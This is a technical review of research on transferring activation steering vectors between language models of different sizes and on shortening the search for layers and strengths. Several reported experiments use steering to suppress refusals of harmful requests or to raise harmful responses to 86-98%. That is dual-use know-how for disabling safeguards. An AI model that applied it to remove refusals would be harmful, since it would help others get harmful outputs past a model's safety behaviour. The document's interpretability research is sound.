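Suppose the small model has two coordinates, the large one has three, and *A* turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 3*y*, *x* + *y*). If the small model's average activation is (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the steering vector is (2, 0), which the map turns into (4, 0, 2). The vector's length grows from 2 to about 4.5, so a good map converts the strength as well as the direction, and the small model's multiplier could stay the same. The fixed vector *p* cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, but Bello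 and colleagues' formula adds *p* to the mapped vector, which mixes in something unrelated to the behaviour.

Researchers mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They fitted the map on text such as ten million tokens of The Pile, a general training corpus. In the main test, they tried to stop the 9B model from refusing harmful requests. The mapped vector lowered refusals about as much as a vector computed on the 9B model itself, judging by 15 responses at each steering strength.

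Bello and colleagues transferred only the direction of the steering vectors. Before training the map, they swept layers and strengths on both models, then connected two layers that already worked. They also scaled the steering vectors to length one, which discarded any information about strength in the map's output.

Bello and colleagues also ran a broader test on the multiple-choice tasks of Tan and colleagues. At each steering strength, they compared the 9B model's answers under the mapped vector with its answers under its own vector, and found high correlations on most tasks. But the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector had any effect, because both sets of answers would match the unsteered model's. The refusal test is therefore more informative, though smaller.

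Bello and colleagues' direct evidence for a shared linear structure is weaker than it looks. They used a linear map to predict the 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features of the 2B model from those of the 9B model, which left a total error of about 114. If every feature has length one, as is usual for Gemma's autoencoders, the error before any fitting would be √16,384, or 128, and a fit with 3,584 unrelated predictors would reduce it to about 113 by chance. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, possibly because those matrices had larger entries to begin with. They also mention that another group, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results with similar maps.

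### A small model's vector in a model fourteen times as large

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), a separate team, Huang, Huang and colleagues, mapped vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the two Llama models have the same width, the team could also add one model's vector to the other without a map, as a control. The table shows the probability that Llama 3.1 gave to corrigible answers.

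| Vector added to Llama 3.1 8B | Corrigible answers |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Its own | 90.1% |
| Llama 2's, with the learned map | 90.6% |
| Llama 2's, without a map | 48.1% |
| Llama 2's, with a random map | 45.5% |

Without the right map, the model performed close to chance when choosing between two answers. Equal width therefore does not guarantee that a vector will transfer, even between two generations of the same model family.

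The team also tested what it calls weak-to-strong transfer, from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B. A vector for harmfulness made the 0.5B model give harmful responses in at most 54% of cases. When the same vector was mapped to the 7B model, the rate of harmful responses was 86% according to the paper's text and 88% according to its figure. The 7B model's own vector also reached 88%, and the rate was zero without steering.

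This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the team fitted the map on the same texts it had used to compute the steering vector, and the harmfulness set has only 128 entries. With fewer texts than coordinates (Qwen2 0.5B has 896), a linear map can usually reproduce the large model's activations on those texts exactly. Such a map also turns each difference between a harmful and a harmless text in the small model into the corresponding difference in the large one. The mapped vector is therefore a combination of the large model's own differences, so it was almost certain to resemble the vector computed directly from the large model.

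Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test on the three larger models by fitting the maps on texts about unrelated concepts. Vectors from the other models then produced harmful responses in 32% to 94% of cases across the six combinations, compared with 88% to 98% when the maps were fitted on the harmfulness texts. The rate without steering was only 0% to 4%, so the models seem to share some structure, but a good part of the original success came from fitting the map to the concept itself.

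The team chose settings differently for different concepts. For the seven taken from contrastive activation addition, they used a multiplier of 1 and a layer fixed in advance for each target model, which was layer 13 in both Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2. At that multiplier, the mapped vectors did about as well as the target models' own vectors, which is again what we would expect if the map mostly recovers the target's own contrast.

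For the other four concepts, the team tuned the strength by hand for every pair of models. For harmfulness, Llama 2's vector took a strength of 4, Qwen2's took 8 and Llama 3.1's took 1.5, whichever of the three models they steered. We would expect this if the map converted strength correctly. But the pattern did not hold for the other concepts. Llama 3.1's vector for fear, for example, took a strength of 1 on Llama 3.1, 1.5 on Llama 2 and 6 on Qwen2.

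Mapping also saves little work when the vector is an ordinary difference of means. Fitting a map means running the large model on many texts, and Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens for theirs. Their refusal vector needed only 256 prompts, so finding it directly on the large model would have taken much less compute. A map is worthwhile when it serves many vectors, or when each vector takes a lot of work to obtain.

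### Trained vectors in models of the same shape

Training vectors by reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for every layer of a model, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the whole set to the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-specialized versions of the same model. These versions have the same width and depth, so the vectors needed no mapping. The experiment shows how well vectors work when only the model's training differs, but it doesn't test transfer across sizes.

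The table gives the gain from borrowed vectors as a share of the gain from the recipient's own.

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
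| Qwen2.5 7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1 | 0.28 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.74 | 1 | not tested |

Half of the vector sets taken from another model produced about a third of the full gain or less, and one made the receiving model worse. Vectors from a base model worked much better in its instruct version (0.55 to 0.94) than vectors from the instruct version worked in the base model (0.28 to 0.38).

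Sinii and colleagues added each vector to the same layer at its original length and describe no new search on the recipient model, so a different strength might have recovered some of the lost gain. But the models had the same width, number of layers and ancestry, which are the easiest conditions for a transfer. Between released models of different sizes, a vector or setting has to work despite differences in both shape and training.

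## How can the search on a large model be shortened?

To compute a steering vector on a large model, researchers must run the contrast prompts through it, and they can record activations at every layer in the same pass. Several groups have used these activations to predict which layers or strengths are worth testing, so that the model generates steered text for only a few settings.

### Ranking layers by separability

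*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) applied the discriminability index, *d*′, to steering. The index measures how cleanly a steering vector separates the texts it came from. At each layer, the experimenter projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages, one for texts with the behaviour (+) and one for texts without it (−), then computes

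*d*′ = |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋| / √(½(*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²))

where *μ* is a group's average position on the line and *σ* its standard deviation. Suppose we scale the line so that the averages lie at −1 and +1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, *d*′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1. With a standard deviation of 2, it is only 1. If the positions follow bell curves, about 6% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint in the first case and 31% in the second.

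Researchers first used *d*′ to compare behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose two groups were better separated. It was also more reliable when the differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions.

Hundia and colleagues used the index to choose layers instead. They ranked 22 layers by *d*′, tried five steering strengths at the top layer or at each of the top three, and picked the best result on validation questions. This takes 5 or 15 runs per behaviour, compared with 110 for the full sweep. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that this method recovered, across five behaviours and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

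| Task | Activations used for the vector | Top layer | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended | last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

In multiple choice, the median accuracy with the top three layers was 2 percentage points below the full sweep's, or one question in a test set of 50. But some results were worse. For hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B, the top three layers reached 66%, compared with 80% for the full sweep. For sycophancy on the same model, they reached 82%, below the 86% accuracy without steering.

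Hundia and colleagues also checked open-ended answers for fluency, because the grading model sometimes gave high behaviour scores to repetitive nonsense. They discarded any setting that produced four or more non-fluent answers out of 32.

The ranking of layers by *d*′ matters more than the value of *d*′. Vectors taken from the last token before the response had peak values between 15.6 and 29.3, compared with at most 6.9 for response averages, but they did not lead to better layer choices. For survival instinct in multiple choice, *d*′ never exceeded 1.9, but the top-ranked layer still matched the full sweep on two of the three models.

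Predictions for single inputs were much less successful. Hundia and colleagues projected each steered answer onto the same line to see whether its position showed that steering had worked. In multiple choice, the correlations between position and success were 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high *d*′, but −0.07 to 0.30 for the other two. In open-ended text, the results varied widely between behaviours and models. A high *d*′ can therefore shorten a search, but someone still has to grade the answers.

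### Does separability beat a random layer?

The comparison with a full sweep doesn't include testing three randomly chosen layers at five strengths each, which might also recover much of the gain. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared layer rankings with random choice on six personality traits, using yes-or-no questions. Its separability score is the share of the spread along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the two groups. This share rises with *d*′, but *TopoSteer* rescales every coordinate first, so its ranking may differ from one based on *d*′. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer when steering one layer.

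| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | *TopoSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Choosing a layer by separability alone worked worse than choosing one at random on three of the five models. LayerNavigator, an older method that adds a score for how well the individual differences agree in direction, did better than random choice on all five, though on one model by only 0.02 points.

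This suggests that testing three layers at five strengths accounts for part of the 97%. It doesn't refute the result of Hundia and colleagues, because Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of 1 and had no validation step to detect a bad layer.

*TopoSteer* itself ranks layers by nearly the opposite property. It computes a difference vector for each pair of texts and scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines connecting these vectors, so the score is high when the examples differ a lot from one another. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the variation between examples grows while the group averages stay fixed, their score rises and separability falls. Both kinds of score have done well in some tests, so neither is safe to use without testing the layers it picks. W2S-Multi, a method that learns from such tests, averaged 81.3% over the five models and several layer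 counts, compared with 78.9% for *TopoSteer*, but took about twice as long.

Width creates a further problem for *d*′, because a steering vector partly fits the noise in its own training texts. Suppose a behaviour had no effect on the activations and every coordinate were independent noise. The two averages would still differ slightly by chance, and a vector built from *N* pairs would separate those same texts with a *d*′ of about √(2*d*/*N*), where *d* is the width. For 300 pairs, that is 5.2 at width 4,096 and 7.4 at width 8,192. The true effect must be smaller, because real activations vary along far fewer directions and paired prompts cancel much of the noise. Hundia and colleagues measured maximum *d*′ values of only 1.7 to 2.5 for two behaviours. But the effect could still make the wrong layers look best on a wide model. Computing the vector on half of the pairs and *d*′ on the other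 half avoids this without extra computation.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses a cut-off instead of a ranking. It steers a layer only if the vector classifies its own training texts with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, above 0.7. If the scores for the two classes form bell curves and the classifier divides them at the midpoint, an F1 of 0.7 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1, so the cut-off would rule out only poorly separated layers.

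### Agreement between examples and a fixed budget

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rank layers by how well the individual differences agree. For each concept, they record 500 differences at the last token of the prompt, using five pairs of instructions and 100 questions. A layer's alignment is the average cosine between all pairs of these differences. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction and near 0 if their directions are unrelated.

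They then keep the 15 best-aligned layers and let an optimizer choose which combination of layer and strength to test next, based on the results so far. With a budget of 50 trials, this search needed on average 39.8% fewer trials than a search over all layers to reach 95% of the best score it found. Each search is measured against its own best score, so a restricted search that missed the best layer could still look fast. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the final scores were nearly as high as without the restriction.

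Alignment can also help predict which concepts will need a longer search. The differences may agree for one question but point in another direction for the next, so their average fits each question poorly. Robertson and colleagues call this variation granularity and measure it before any steering. Concepts with higher granularity needed more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower scores (−0.46). For these concepts, a search with few trials is more likely to end with a bad setting.

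### Reading the answer early with the logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Billa turned it into a score for each layer:

score(*ℓ*) = prompts whose correct next word ranks first at layer *ℓ* / all prompts

If the lens gives the right word for 22 of 88 prompts, the score is 0.25. Computing the score takes one forward pass per prompt and no training.

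Across 24 simple concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how strongly steering could shift the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because concepts that score zero at every layer hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. In the Pythia models, the correlation rose with size from 0.42 to 0.86.

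Within a concept, correlations between a layer's score and its steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. Both the score and the effect rise towards the output, and after accounting for depth the pooled correlation was 0.51. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the highest-scoring layer gave at least 99.7% of the best effect for four of five types of completion. For the fifth, geography, the last layer scored highest, but steering there did almost nothing. Excluding that layer led to the right choice of layer.

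Billa suggests giving up on a concept if its score never exceeds 0.05 and trying to steer if it exceeds 0.1. Steering can still fail when the score is high. The score for "odd" versus "even" reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the vector did not point towards the word "odd" in the output.

The score's main restriction is that the answer has to be a single token. No single word stands for sycophancy or corrigibility, so the score can't rank layers for those behaviours. For refusal, Billa instead measured separability, which closely tracked the steering effect across eight layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

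The scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Researchers can therefore use a small model to decide which concepts to drop before they search for settings on a larger one.

### Predicting a usable strength

None of these layer scores gives the strength. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier, SteerBoost, on their labelled collection of steered answers to predict the outcome from the first few tokens:

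1. Generate up to six tokens with steering.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without steering, and compare the activations at several layers.
3. Predict whether the full answer would be too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered.

The direction in which steering moved the activations was more informative than the distance, and the first two tokens carried over 75% of the useful information. The classifier recognized 87% to 93% of the answers that were steered too strongly, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as weak.

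To choose a strength for one prompt, Fan and colleagues used a classifier to rank all the candidates by predicted success, then generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every candidate, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The method also worked on concepts left out of the classifier's training. But training the classifier takes many labelled answers. A large model would have to generate its own answers for this unless a classifier trained on a small model also worked on the large one, which hasn't been tested. Even without a classifier, stopping any run whose first sentence is incoherent could save tokens.

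Khan and colleagues found a measure that can be computed without running the model and that, in some models, correlates with how strongly a sparse-autoencoder feature must be steered. The measure is how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, calculated as the average cosine between its direction and those of the 50 nearest other features. Pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, so features in crowded neighbourhoods should need less strength if those neighbours promote the same behaviour. On Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the smallest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 percentage points was −0.55. The correlation was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B and absent among the responsive features of Qwen3 8B.

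Crowding can be used to rank features by the steering strength they need, but it barely predicts the strength itself. A user could test crowded features first, but would still have to search for each feature's coefficient.

### Evidence above 10 billion parameters

Only two of these studies steered a model with more than 10 billion parameters.

| Measurement | What it helps to choose | Study | Largest model steered |
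|---|---|---|---|
| *d*′ | layer | Hundia and colleagues | 9B |
| Separability and spread of differences | layer | Nguyen and colleagues | 32B |
| Alignment of differences | layers to search | Robertson and colleagues | 27B |
| Logit-lens score | concept and layer | Billa | 8B |
| First generated tokens | strength for each prompt | Fan and colleagues | 3B |
| Crowding of features | feature | Khan and colleagues | 9B |

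The 32B result provides little evidence for ranking the ways of choosing a single layer. All of them, including random choice, raised the rate of the intended answer by less than one percentage point. The unsteered model already gave that answer 83% of the time, and stronger steering might have revealed larger differences. Alignment therefore has the best support on a large model, based on the Gemma 3 27B result. Using *d*′ on a 70B model is an extrapolation that a careful search should check.

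### A worked search from 32 layers to 80

Suppose someone has tuned honesty steering on Llama 3.1 8B and wants to steer the 70B version. The 8B model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The other measurements in this example are invented. On the small model, steering worked best at layer 13, where the residual stream had length 8 and the difference of means had length 2. The best multiplier was 1.5, so the push had length 3, or 0.375 of the stream's length.

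1. *Convert the layer to a window.* The same relative depth gives layer 32.5. Earlier results on Llama models put the best layer between 26 and 40, so the search covers those 15 layers. Only the relative depth carries over. If *d*′ peaks well outside the window, or the best score later turns out to be at layer 26 or 40, the window was wrong.

2. *Measure lengths on the large model.* One pass over the contrast prompts gives new steering vectors and the median length of the stream at every layer, leaving out the first token. Say that at layer 30 the stream has length 12 and the contrast 3.6. The prompts and token positions carry over, but the vectors do not. If a few coordinates account for most of the stream's length, as may happen in Gemma 3, relative strength is a poor unit and the contrast is a better one.

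3. *Convert the strength.* At layer 30, keeping the same fraction of the stream calls for a push of 4.5, and keeping the same multiple of the contrast calls for 5.4. The fixed-length rule divides the relative strength by √2, which gives 3.2. A grid of five relative strengths, 0.19, 0.27, 0.38, 0.53 and 0.75, covers all three predictions. If the predictions had differed by more than the grid's fourfold range, the small model's strength would have been no guide.

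4. *Rank the layers by* d′. This step uses nothing from the small model. The experimenter computes the vector on half of the pairs and *d*′ on the other half, then swaps the halves. Say the top three layers are 28, 29 and 34. Layer 32 joins them as a control, because it is what relative depth alone would have picked. If the two halves produce quite different rankings, the ranking is mostly noise.

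5. *Test four layers at five strengths.* The behaviour questions, the grading instructions and the minimum coherence stay the same as on the small model. The transferred strength has failed if the best result lies at either end of the grid, or if a random vector of the same length changes the answers as much. If layer 32 clearly beats the other three, *d*′ has failed and the relative depth has held up.

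6. *Confirm the winner on new questions.* The best of 20 settings will look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. The experimenter therefore compares it with the unsteered model on unseen behaviour questions and on three capability tests, at least one of which requires long written answers. The setting fails if the effect disappears or the loss of accuracy exceeds the budget, which happened to most settings under the strictest budget in Raj's experiments.

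In the table, each combination of layer and strength is one run. The last column is calculated for 112 test prompts, the number in Herbster and colleagues' honesty test.

| Search on the 80-layer model | Runs | Answers to generate and grade |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers, five strengths | 400 | 44,800 |
| Window of 15 layers, five strengths | 75 | 8,400 |
| Window of 15 layers, optimizer with 50 trials | 50 | 5,600 |
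| Four layers, five strengths | 20 | 2,240 |

The short search takes 20 runs, which is 5% of the 400 in the full sweep. Both also need one unsteered run for comparison and eight runs for the final confirmation, so the totals are 29 and 409, and the short search takes 7% as many runs overall.

These totals leave out the runs on the small model, where a full sweep takes 32 × 5 = 160. If the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, that equals about 18 runs on the 70B model, nearly as many as the short search. Grading an answer takes the same work whichever model wrote it, so the small sweep would also need eight times as much grading as the short search. The full sweep is worthwhile if someone has already run it or if several larger models will use the result. Otherwise, testing only layers 11 to 16 of the small model takes 30 runs, but it would miss a behaviour's best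 layer if that layer lies outside this range.

If one of the warning signs appears, the experimenter can widen the search in stages. Testing the rest of the window adds 55 runs, and testing all the remaining layers adds another 325. Every stage uses the same relative strengths, so earlier results can be reused and the whole search takes no more than the 400 runs of a full sweep.
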